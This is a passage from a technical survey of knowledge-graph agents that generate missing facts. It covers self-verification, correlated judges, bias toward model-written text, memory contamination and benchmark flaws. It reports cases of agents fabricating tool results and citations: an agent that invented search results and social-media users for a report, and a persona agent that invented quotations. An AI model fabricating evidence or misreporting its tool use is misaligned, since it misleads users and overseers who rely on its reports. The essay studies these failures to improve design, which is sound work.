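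"Weak unless someone has measured this model's accuracy on this kind of fact" would be a better rule than "always weak". Recording the measured accuracy would also help, since a single label doesn't distinguish a coin flip from a near certainty. Even a triple that the model recalls with 99% reliability is well-supported testimony rather than an observation, because it didn't come from the graph.

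### Five agreements and one belief

Generate-on-Graph tries to make its guesses more reliable by having the model draft them several times and then check the drafts. Repeated drafts will expose an occasional slip, such as a wrong time zone for Cupertino from a model that usually gives Pacific time. They won't help if the model has learned something false, because the drafts will repeat it.

Bayes' rule shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a generated triple has a probability of 0.6 of being true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A check approves 80% of true triples and 20% of false ones, so an approval is four times as likely if the triple is true. This factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

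1.5 × 4 = 6, and 6 / (6 + 1) = 0.857

If five independent checks all approve a triple, the odds that it is true rise to 1.5 × 4⁵ = 1,536, a probability of 0.9993. But if the other four approvals merely repeat the first, they add no factors of 4, and the probability stays at 0.857. The chance that the triple is false is then one in seven instead of about one in 1,500, although the record contains five approvals in both cases.

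Real checks tend to fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of a panel of nine language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

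effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For the panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five checks with the same correlation would be worth about 1.95 independent checks. Raising 4 to the power of 1.95 gives a rough estimate for the middle case.

| How the five checks relate | Worth in independent checks | Probability that the triple is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.9993 |
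| As correlated as the nine judges | About 1.95 | About 0.96 |
| Copies of one belief | 1 | 0.857 |

Even a probability of 0.857 may be too high when a model checks its own triple. The starting probability of 0.6 already reflects the belief that led the model to write the triple. If the check only consults that belief again, it approves true and false triples about equally often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 0.6.

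### What happens when models check their own facts

The evidence is mixed on how far a model's check differs from its first answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a procedure close to Generate-on-Graph's on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions set. Each model wrote 128 answers per question, rated every answer for correctness, and kept the ones it rated highly. The largest model, Qwen-2 72B, started at 41.45% accuracy and gained 0.28 of a percentage point. No model in that family gained as much as one point. The same procedure did help with arithmetic problems. Song and colleagues suggest that getting a trivia question right depends simply on whether the model learned the fact, so checking its own answers helps little.

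Davidson and colleagues dispute that as a general conclusion. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce the answer before the ability to recognize it. On this account, a check helps with facts that a model has half learned. It is useless for facts that barely appeared in training and largely redundant for those the model has learned well, which could explain the flat result on Natural Questions.

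The basketball scores fall in the middle range, where checking is useful. GPT 5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time when shown it and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Approval was therefore 0.80 / 0.12, or about 6.7 times, as likely for a true score as for a false one, which is better than the check in the worked example. However, the experimenters made up the false scores. In a gap-filling agent, the model generates the false candidates itself because they are plausible by its own estimate, so the check will probably catch fewer of them. More reasoning left overall checking accuracy about the same and made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

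In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. A checker of this kind could therefore approve a generated triple that is no longer true.

Designers should worry most about the errors a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error consistent if all of them repeated it. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but their consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The team then tested ways of detecting errors, using a score (AUROC) on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method based on disagreement between samples scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. Scores for asking the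 model whether its answer was true fell less, by roughly 0.09 to 0.15.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shows that a model's repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer. Students on a graduate course put hard science questions to models from the GPT-4.1 family, taking 50 samples for each question. The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on about three-quarters of its entries, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the questions the model was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. Agreement still predicted correctness to some extent for all the models. These were multiple-choice questions that called for reasoning, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the 48% doesn't carry over to recalled triples in a current system, but the pattern of stable, repeated error matters for gap filling.

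### Asking a different model

A model that checks its own answers may have the same blind spots that produced its errors, so a different model seems a better checker. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A detector caught more of the consistent errors when it also used a second model's internal signals.

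Other results are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially if both were accurate overall. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

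These findings are compatible with the 9.6% figure because the tasks differ. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the second model had to produce the same wrong answer every time without being shown it. In a multiple-choice test, the wrong answer is among the options. Verifying a generated triple is like the multiple-choice test, since the model only has to accept a plausible falsehood that another model generated.

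Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this situation directly, with 15 open models judging the same fixed claims. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent checkers that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them. If the checkers are correlated at 0.25, about what the team measured for the models' written verdicts, both will accept 8%. In the worst comparison, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

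Pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim, and each checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. In judgments read from the models' internal activations, mixed pairs had less correlated errors than same-family pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. Another way of reading the activations gave same-family pairs a slight advantage.

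Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If a model answers yes when asked whether 61 is less than 72, and yes again when asked separately whether 61 is greater than 72, one of the answers must be wrong. An agent could check generated triples the same way, by asking separately whether Cupertino is on Pacific time and whether it is on Eastern time. The test misses errors that are consistent, so a model that accepted "Orangemen" and rejected "Otto the Orange" would pass.

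A check against the graph adds information that the model didn't write. Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, compares candidate answers with stored triples and marks each condition in the question as satisfied, violated or unknown. If the question asks for compounds that treat a disease without causing a certain side effect, a stored triple linking a candidate to that side effect is grounds for rejecting it. In a test with simulated candidates, removing the violators raised the share of correct ones from 17% to 62%. These rejections meet Romanchuk and Bondar's standard because each rests on a stored triple or an entity's recorded type. But the method marks a relation as satisfied only if the graph already stores it. For a missing triple, the result is always "unknown", so the check can sometimes rule out a guess but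 can't confirm it.

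## What happens to a generated fact after it enters the record

Once a generated triple is in the record, the model rereads it before each later action, usually alongside triples from the graph. The triple can affect a single answer or the rest of the run. If the agent saves it, it can also affect later runs that contain no information about how it was generated.

### Generated and retrieved text side by side

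*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on how a model handles generated and retrieved material together, though it used passages of text instead of triples. It tested which passage a language model follows when one written by a model and one from Wikipedia give different answers. For each question, the team took the top Wikipedia passage from a search program and had a model write a background passage of about the same length, roughly 100 words. The model then answered the question from each passage alone. The team kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two was correct. They then gave the model both passages in random order and asked again.

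GPT-4 answered questions from Natural Questions using both a passage it had generated and a retrieved passage. It answered 91.34% correctly on the 1,120 questions where only the generated passage had the right answer, but 17.69% on the 763 where only the retrieved passage did. It had answered all 763 correctly from the retrieved passage alone, so adding its own wrong passage made it miss more than four-fifths of them. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models scored between 15% and 22% on their own sets of questions where only the retrieved passage was right.

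The team summarised a model's leaning in one number. Let ρ_gen be the share of final answers that match the answer from the generated passage alone, and ρ_ret the share that match the answer from the retrieved one:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

A model that always follows the generated passage scores 1, and one that always follows the retrieved passage scores −1. The ideal score is −1 when only the retrieved passage is right.

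The team concluded that confirmation bias wasn't the key factor in GPT-3.5's preference for generated passages. A passage the model wrote will tend to agree with its memory, so they tested it on questions where its answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed the generated passage on 67.83% of these questions and the retrieved one on 12.91%, which gives a DiffGR of 54.92 / 80.74 = 0.68, compared with 0.66 on the full set. It gave its answer from memory less than 1% of the time.

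The team found better support for two other explanations. The first is that generated passages resemble the question more closely (an average word overlap of 0.37 against 0.18 on one set). The bias was generally stronger where this gap was wider, but the team could show only a correlation because they couldn't get models to write dissimilar passages that still answered the question. The second is that generated passages are more complete. Search systems cut articles into fixed lengths, so a retrieved passage often ends partway through a point. When the team cut the generated passages in the same way, keeping similarity about equal, DiffGR on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5.

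Both explanations could plausibly apply to triples. A gap-filling agent writes a triple in reply to its own question, so the triple tends to use the question's words. "Located_in" is much closer in wording to "which province is Montreal in?" than base.biblioness.bibs_location.state is, the stored relation the agent passed over. A stored triple that ends in an unnamed node also resembles a passage that breaks off too early. But this is an extrapolation from paragraphs, and the size of the effect could be quite different for triples.

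### Whether the bias has lasted

The bias also appears in somewhat newer models. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Align Documents to Questions*, repeated the test with a correct retrieved passage and an incorrect generated one. Llama-3-8B answered 19.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly and Mistral-7B 16.1%. When a small model first rewrote the retrieved passages in a style closer to the question, the scores rose to 77.4% and 72.6%. This fits the similarity explanation, although a rewriter that sees the question can also move the answer to the front, which changes more than style. Both models tested are small open models, so these figures may not hold for frontier models.

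*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against a general bias toward a model's own text. The team had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written passages, then inserted true or false answers into both versions. They report that the models showed no overall self-preference when answering from these passages, and that factual accuracy significantly influenced the choice. However, Llama rated its own passages as more relevant, by about half a point out of five on Natural Questions. The team also found that models favoured passages phrased like the user's question. A paraphrase keeps the content of the original, so this design removes much of the difference in completeness and directness that remained in the earlier experiment, which helps reconcile the two results.

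If the cause is how the text reads, using a different model as the reader should help only a little. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 2024 results for four models that each read passages by all four. The average DiffGR was 0.595 when a model read its own passages, 0.555 when it read those of another model in its family, and 0.393 when it read those of a model from a different family. These averages are rough because they cover only four models, but even the lowest is well above zero, and the ideal score on these questions was −1.

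### Whether a tool result carries extra weight

A generated triple also appears under the heading "Observation", which might make the model more likely to use it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested a similar effect on Claude Opus 5. The model had to give an item's colour code or abstain, and the only information about the code in the conversation was a wrong value that Bronder had planted. The model adopted the wrong code in 0 of 22 usable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant statement, and in 14 of 24 when it appeared in a tool result. A repeat four days later gave 0 of 24 and 7 of 24.

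A third experiment complicates this apparent effect of the tool result. Bronder told the model in advance that it would receive two records, then put both in the final message, one as a tool result and the other as ordinary text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the ordinary text, so the tool-result format was not necessary. A likely explanation is that the model uses whatever is presented as material for the task, and that a tool result is one way of presenting it as such. Generate-on-Graph's prompt does this directly by requiring an answer that appeared in the triples.

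In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that looked up the correct code. The model called the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. The planted code led to wrong answers only when the model had nothing to check it against, and an agent that has just generated a missing triple usually has nothing to check it against either.

### How an early error shapes later steps

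A language model bases each new word on everything before it, so later statements have to fit an early false one. This can lead to what researchers have since 2023 called hallucination snowballing, in which the model makes further false claims that it would not otherwise have made, to stay consistent with the first.

In a multi-hop search, a false generated triple can lead an agent to retrieve facts that are true but useless. Suppose an agent generates a triple that puts a company's headquarters in the wrong town, then searches that town and retrieves its time zone, county and population. A reader who checks the retrieved triples will find them all in the graph. Only the generated triple is wrong, but the genuine ones that follow it describe the wrong town.

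*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied how one wrong value carries through a chain of decisions. In one scenario, an agent handled access requests from "Alice" with a note in its memory that her clearance was "admin", though she was actually a viewer. When the note stated this flatly, all five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing the note to a "system of record" made no difference. When the wording was "Alice is probably an admin", the figure fell to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. The percentages mostly reflect the mix of requests Kwon wrote, so the comparison between wordings is more informative.

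Kwon's models responded to how confidently the note was worded. A triple (head, relation, tail) has no place for "probably", so it always reads as certain. When an agent records an uncertain association as (Syracuse University Athletics, athletics_brand.mascot, Orangemen), it removes the one cue that made those models more cautious. Adding a hedge would not solve the problem either, since most of the models treated "reportedly" much like a plain assertion.

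Kwon also gave three of the models a reliable directory to compare with the note. Wrong grants dropped to zero, and the models still approved the legitimate requests. As in Bronder's run with the lookup tool, the improvement came from a second source.

### When the model writes the tool's reply

In Generate-on-Graph the designers meant the model to write triples. A 2026 bug report for MiroFish, a program with a report-writing agent that queries a knowledge graph, describes a case in which nobody did. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used a ReAct loop. The failure took four steps:

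1. The model wrote a request to a search tool and, in the same response, a made-up result in the format of a real one.
2. The program found the request and ran the real search.
3. It saved the model's whole response to the message history, fabricated result included, and added the real result as a separate message.
4. In later rounds the model read both results and cited the invented one in the report.

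The first section of one test report quoted several social-media users who weren't in the graph or the underlying data. One of them, "VibeCodeKing", was credited with 312 likes and 87 retweets. The search had worked, and its real result was also in the history. A log showing only that the agent called its tool would not have revealed the problem.

This is one person's report about one program, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. It does show that an agent can accidentally turn a claim it generated into apparent evidence because a line of code saves too much. The proposed fix is to strip any result the model wrote before saving the response, and to forbid the model in the prompt to invent data. The first step is much more reliable because the program can identify which results its tools returned. Neo4j's *Amnesia Is All You Need*, a blog post from a graph-database company, gives an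 example of instructions failing. Its agent, which played the philosopher Seneca, had tools for searching a graph of his writings but never called them, and about two in three of its quotations were invented or heavily paraphrased. Ordering it to call a search tool before every response made no difference.

A user who sees only the finished report can't detect either failure. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to assume that the agent called the email service and that the service returned three messages.

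### How a saved guess comes back as a retrieved fact

Generate-on-Graph, as Xu and colleagues describe it, uses generated triples to answer the question at hand. Other agents keep what they conclude, either in a memory that later sessions search or in the graph itself. If an agent adds the mascot triple to the graph G, the new graph is

G′ = G ∪ {(Syracuse University Athletics, athletics_brand.mascot, Orangemen)}

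The next time someone asks about the mascot, the agent runs an ordinary search, and a fixed query returns "Orangemen". By any definition, this is now a retrieved triple. The new session's transcript contains no Generate action, so even someone who reads every line will find nothing wrong.

Several of the safeguards described earlier now reinforce the error. Romanchuk and Bondar accept the result of a database query as an observation, so they would accept the generated fact when a valid query returns it. Kitzelmann's method, which marks a condition as "unknown" when the graph has no triple for it, would mark this one "satisfied". Both assume that everything in the store came from outside the model. After the write, that assumption is false, and the generated fact can't be told apart from the rest unless the store also records each triple's origin.

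*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store something from its authority to influence a later decision. Storing a guess is harmless until the agent retrieves it and treats it as established fact. The survey, which covers 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad entry. Deleting the mascot triple, for example, would leave any triples the agent had inferred from it in place.

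Memory software can remove signs of doubt from a remark before an agent reads it. Kwon gave two products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations containing a hedged remark about Alice's promotion. Both rewrote it as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Memory software can also cause harm without an attacker. In one set of sessions, Alice really had been promoted but later lost the role in a session that the memory software didn't receive. Both products kept the old fact, and an agent using them wrongly granted 69% and 75% of requests. This false belief began as a person's true remark rather than a model's guess, but a saved guess would go through the same rewriting.

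Better search doesn't filter out a false fact once it is stored. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false memory, such as the wrong year for Alice's graduation, is as relevant, new and recent as the right one would be, so filters based on those qualities can't separate them, and even a perfect retriever would return the false one. Some retrievers may even rank it above human-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the retriever E5, after training on relevance labels, ranked model-written passages above human ones on 12 of 13 collections. Another retriever, Contriever, favoured human-written passages on five of them. These results apply to memories that rank passages of text, whereas a fixed query to a graph returns every matching triple, whoever wrote it.

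### Stores that fill with their own errors

If an agent keeps writing conclusions to a store and reading them back, errors in the store may die out or take over. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures which happens when the agent can add records but never delete them. Each store started with some false records, and the agent repeatedly read a random selection of records, answered a question and saved its answer.

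A short calculation gives the tipping point when false records are still rare. Say that a small share f of the store is false and the agent reads k records at a time. About kf of its reads will include a false record. If the agent then repeats the falsehood with probability γ, a share kfγ of the new records will be false. The store gets worse when this exceeds the share already there:

kfγ > f, or γ > 1/k

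An agent that reads five records at a time would spread an error if it copied the error more than one time in five. Reading more records lowers this threshold because the agent has more chances to see a single false record.

The 1/k rule correctly predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs on real facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Runs tended to end with the store either mostly cleaned of errors or almost entirely false. The original true records can't disappear, so the store could become at most 99.4% false, and some runs finished within two records of that limit. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't prevent this, and false records took over in all 20 runs of one test.

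The model's prior knowledge affected how often it copied false records. When every record it read was false, it copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of the facts where its prior knowledge was weakest and 41% for the third where it was strongest. This is a problem for gap filling, because the missing facts tend to be obscure.

These runs show how contamination spreads once present, but they don't estimate how often it occurs in deployed systems. The experimenters planted the first false records themselves, and in many runs those records made up 90% of the store. The results also depend on how the agent searches, since replacing random selection with similarity search changed the takeover rate by 50 percentage points. Two findings are still relevant to design. Outside checks helped more early in a store's life than late, and a rule that admitted only records consistent with existing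 ones made the problem worse because it protected the false majority.

### What completion systems check before adding a triple

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises developers to check a model's output against reference material before saving it and, if they find a fabrication, to re-examine everything the agent wrote in that session. Systems that complete knowledge graphs must also decide whether to save each new triple, and some do so without consulting any outside material.

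OMNIA is one of these. Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIA*, designed it mainly for graphs that a language model has extracted from text, where the model often misses facts that the text implies. It starts by grouping entities that share a relation and a tail:

C(r, t) = {h : (h, r, t) ∈ G}

OMNIA takes each fact the graph records about one member of a group and proposes it as a candidate fact about the others. In the team's example, a COVID-19 graph records that remdesivir and chloroquine both inhibit the virus and that remdesivir treats it, so OMNIA proposes (chloroquine, treats, sars-cov-2). Many of these candidates are wrong, so OMNIA uses a model trained on the graph's structure to discard the least likely ones, then a language model to check whether the rest make sense. Ieng and colleagues report improvements of up to 23 points over strong baselines in F1, a score that penalizes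 both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected triples.

Neither check looks for a source. Ieng and colleagues define a missing triple as one that the original text entails, but OMNIA works only from the graph, so it tests whether a triple is plausible. In the chloroquine example, the supporting sentence in the original text says that the US drug regulator approved *emergency use* of the drug for treating COVID-19. The triple is the stronger claim that chloroquine treats the virus, and a later reader of the graph cannot tell that a qualification is missing.

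The checks are much better than none, and working from the graph is reasonable when the original text is unavailable. The risk grows if OMNIA runs again on a graph it has already extended. One false triple can put a drug in the wrong group, where OMNIA would generate candidates that give the drug the other members' properties and give them the drug's. Some of these candidates would look more plausible than they should, because the structural model would be learning from a graph that contains the error.

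## Why answer accuracy does not show where an answer came from

False generated triples are more harmful because the usual tests score only the final answer and so can rarely expose them. Under Hits@1, "Quebec" counts as correct whether the agent read it from Freebase or the model generated it one round earlier.

### Graph and memory in a single score

Xu and colleagues ran Generate-on-Graph with four language models on three versions of the graph. The table gives Hits@1 on CWQ, in per cent.

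| Model | Complete graph | 40% of crucial triples deleted | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 55.6 |

GPT-4 scored 60.4 with the damaged graph, 4.8 points more than it scored alone. Llama-3 gained 0.6 points. GPT-4 may have answered different questions correctly with and without the graph, so the 4.8-point gain doesn't show how much of its score came from the graph and how much came from memory.

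The agent with the damaged graph answered 60.4% of the questions correctly, and the model alone answered 55.6%. If the two sets of correct answers overlap as much as possible, only the agent was right on 4.8% of the questions. If they overlap as little as possible, both were right on 60.4 + 55.6 − 100 = 16.0%, and only the agent was right on 44.4%. The share that only the agent got right is probably nearer 4.8%, since the same model does the reasoning in both runs. Question-by-question results would give the exact share, but they wouldn't show which source the agent used when both were right, because it may have retrieved something the model also knew.

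When more of the graph was deleted, the agent did worse than the model alone. At 80% deletion, Generate-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 scored 34.4% on CWQ and 56.5% on WebQSP, while GPT-3.5 without a graph scored 38.8% and 62.6%. Longer searches may be part of the reason, since Xu and colleagues expect the agent to lose track of the question more often as its record grows.

The graph matters much more when the model can answer few questions without it. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.0% of CWQ questions alone and 39.3% as a Generate-on-Graph agent with 40% of the crucial triples missing from the graph. Working in steps may account for some of this 26-point gain, but a gain that large is hard to explain unless the graph also helped a good deal. Whether the same method depends mainly on retrieval or on memory can therefore vary with the model.

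### What removing the Generate action shows

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of generated triples by preventing an agent using Qwen-1.5 from writing them. Its score on CWQ fell from 50.6% to 48.6% at 40% deletion, and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the complete graph. They explain that an agent without the Generate action searches the graph more thoroughly, while one that has it may stop searching and generate instead.

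A two-point effect is small for a sample of about 1,000 questions, where a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper also reports two scores, 50.6% and 49.2%, for what appears to be the same model, method and level of deletion. It doesn't explain the difference, though repeated runs can vary at the temperature of 0.7 it used.

Generated triples can be common even if they have only a small effect on the score. The next table shows how often the GPT-3.5 agent used Generate on CWQ and how often it then answered correctly. The last column is calculated from the published figures and assumes that they all describe the same runs.

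| Crucial triples deleted | Questions where the agent used Generate | Hits@1 on those questions | Hits@1 on all questions | Share of all correct answers that involved Generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 53.8% | 55.7% | 20% |
| 20% | 33.8% | 45.5% | 44.9% | 34% |
| 40% | 35.9% | 52.9% | 44.3% | 43% |
| 60% | 39.1% | 45.2% | 36.2% | 49% |
| 80% | 39.8% | 48.7% | 34.4% | 56% |

At 80% deletion, for example, 39.8% × 48.7% gives 19.4 points out of 34.4. So as the graph lost triples, the share of correct answers that involved model-written facts rose from a fifth to more than half. The Hits@1 column alone shows that the agent became less accurate, but not that the basis of its correct answers changed.

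By the same calculation, correct answers that involved Generate account for about 17 points of Qwen-1.5's accuracy at 40% deletion, yet removing the action lowered accuracy by only two points. The agent must have had another way to reach most of those answers. It could sometimes find a different route through the graph, and it could also answer from memory without first writing a triple. Kang and colleagues found that 30.5% of Generate-on-Graph's correct CWQ answers at this level of deletion could not be reached through either stored or generated triples. Removing Generate therefore blocks only one of the two ways memory can enter an answer.

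Xu and colleagues conclude from these rates that most generation leads to correct results. That is true on WebQSP, where both models they tested scored between 51.4% and 66.4% on the Generate questions across all deletion levels. On CWQ, scores exceeded 50% in only two of the ten combinations of model and deletion level, both with GPT-3.5, while Qwen-1.5 scored between 41.7% and 44.2%.

These figures describe final answers, so they don't show whether the generated triples were true. The agent may have reached a correct answer without using a false triple, or a wrong one despite a true triple. Finding out how reliable the generated triples are requires checking the triples themselves.

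### An error analysis that leaves out correct answers

Xu and colleagues also sorted the agent's wrong answers into four types:

- In a generate error, the model writes the wrong entity or "unknown" during the Generate action, as it did with "Orangemen".
- In a decompose error, it loses track of the question. When asked which Spanish basketball team Pablo Laso coaches, the agent found Real Madrid Baloncesto in its first search, then looked up where the team plays and answered "Spain".
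- A hallucination is an answer that the evidence in the context doesn't support, though the model believes it does. The date given for the Giants' World Series win is their example.
- A false negative is a correct answer under a name that the answer key lacks, such as "The US" for "America".

Leaving aside false negatives, they found that most errors were hallucinations. But they use the word more narrowly than usual, for answers that the context doesn't support, and the context includes triples that the model wrote. If the model writes a false triple and then answers from it, the error doesn't count as a hallucination. "Orangemen", for example, is an invented mascot by any ordinary standard, but it belongs to a different category. The share of hallucinations therefore can't show how often the agent's own inventions misled it.

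The analysis also covers only wrong answers, so it can't include "Quebec" or "Guatemala", which were correct. An unsupported triple is hardest to notice in such cases because readers have no reason to check a correct answer.

False negatives lower the score. They are more common when the graph is incomplete, because a generated answer may not use Freebase's name for the entity. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy from generating triples therefore comes from mismatched names, and Hits@1 somewhat understates how often the agent was right.

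### When the model already knows the answers

No-graph scores have risen a great deal since those experiments. In tests by El Khatib and Difallah, GPT-4 answered 55.5% of CWQ questions correctly without a graph, and GPT-5.5 answered 74.0%. Think-on-Graph with GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on the damaged graph and 78.0% on the complete one, only four points higher than GPT-5.5 with no graph. On WebQSP, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with no graph than with the damaged one.

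If a model scores 74% on a test without looking anything up, the test is a poor measure of retrieval. An agent whose search failed completely could answer from memory, and its score would hardly change. This is a particular problem for the deletion test, because the model can still remember a fact after it is deleted from Freebase.

El Khatib and Difallah acknowledge that a model's accuracy without a graph can neither confirm nor rule out memorization. Their system predicts missing triples from the graph's structure. Because it outscores the model alone, they argue that memorized Freebase facts aren't the main reason for its gains. With GPT-5.5 on damaged CWQ, the system scored 75.9%, 1.9 points more than the model without a graph. That margin is some evidence that the graph helped, but it doesn't show how many of the other correct answers came from memory.

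Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. El Khatib and Difallah report that GPT-3.5, prompted to reason step by step without a graph, answered 54.1% of CWQ questions correctly, while Xu and colleagues report 38.8% for the same kind of prompting. The difference may come from the model version or from the scoring, since Xu and colleagues did not accept alternative names for answers on CWQ. El Khatib and Difallah took Generate-on-Graph's score of 44.3% from Xu and colleagues' paper. That score is about ten points below the model alone in their table but more than five points above it in the original, so whether gap filling seems to help depends on which baseline the reader uses.

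Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that a model's training date affects its score in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* They asked three Qwen models questions about films and sport, written in March 2024, without retrieval. Accuracy on the film questions rose from 24.4% for a model with a June 2023 cutoff to 43.9% for one with a mid-2024 cutoff, even though the later model was less than half the size. On fast-changing sports facts, it rose from 3.8% to 27.4%. The later model was also better in general, but it scored only 6.7% higher on a general chatbot ranking.

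One remedy is to generate new questions from scientific papers published after the models' training data ends. On the questions about AI papers, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 37.8% from a plain prompt and 75.7% with the best retrieval system, which leaves much more room to measure what retrieval adds. But newer sources don't fully solve the problem. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-72B answered 87% of the counterfactual questions in this set and 26% of the ordinary multi-hop ones, presumably because models can use general reasoning to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

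Memory also helps less with the IKGWQ questions, because they depend on recent changes to the facts. Kang and colleagues found that Generate-on-Graph with Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.5% of them correctly, compared with 39.3% on damaged CWQ. Some of the difference may be due to harder questions, but the result suggests that small models are worse at filling gaps in recent knowledge than the usual scores imply.

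### Questions that deletion leaves intact or makes unanswerable

How researchers delete triples can also distort the score. Earlier experiments dropped triples at random from the whole graph. *CBR-iKB* (2022) found that dropping half of all triples affected only about 15% of the questions, so the graph still contained the triples needed to answer most of them. Xu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by deleting triples on the gold path.

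Targeted deletion creates the opposite problem, because what remains may not be enough to answer the question. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a case where enough remains. After they removed the triple giving Justin Bieber's nationality as Canadian, a system could still find his country of birth by going from his birthplace, London, Ontario, to Canada. All three systems they tested failed, and two of them answered "Ontario" and "London". This case is a fair test of reasoning, but they concede that other deleted triples can't be inferred from what is left, and that a lower score on those questions is little evidence of how well a system reasons.

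When the deletion test leaves a question with no grounded answer, an agent that requires outside support should abstain. Hits@1 gives no credit for abstaining but full credit for recalling the fact from memory. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how often people get a correct answer, which was a large part of what Xu and colleagues wanted to know, but it rewards the wrong behavior if the aim is an answer that someone can check.

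An earlier benchmark, *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022), did account for abstention. As it deletes facts, it tracks every remaining path to an answer, and it labels a question unanswerable only when all of them are broken.

The ranking of agents can also depend on the deletion rule and the model. Wang and colleagues ran Generate-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph with the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a local graph for each question. With no edges removed, Generate-on-Graph had the higher F1, 81.7 against 79.5. When they removed up to 30% of the edges, starting with those nearest the answer, Generate-on-Graph lost 19.8 points and Think-on-Graph lost 11.4, leaving Generate-on-Graph about six points behind. The ability to write missing facts evidently did little to limit the loss here. We can't tell from the scores whether the model wrote false triples or failed to write any.

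Researchers sometimes infer the cause of a difference in accuracy anyway. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) reports that its agent, which searches the web when triples are missing, outperforms Generate-on-Graph at every level of incompleteness. It attributes this to Generate-on-Graph relying only on the model's internal knowledge. That is plausible, but the new agent was also trained specifically to plan its searches, so the two explanations can't be separated using the accuracy figures alone.

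### A benchmark that takes memory away

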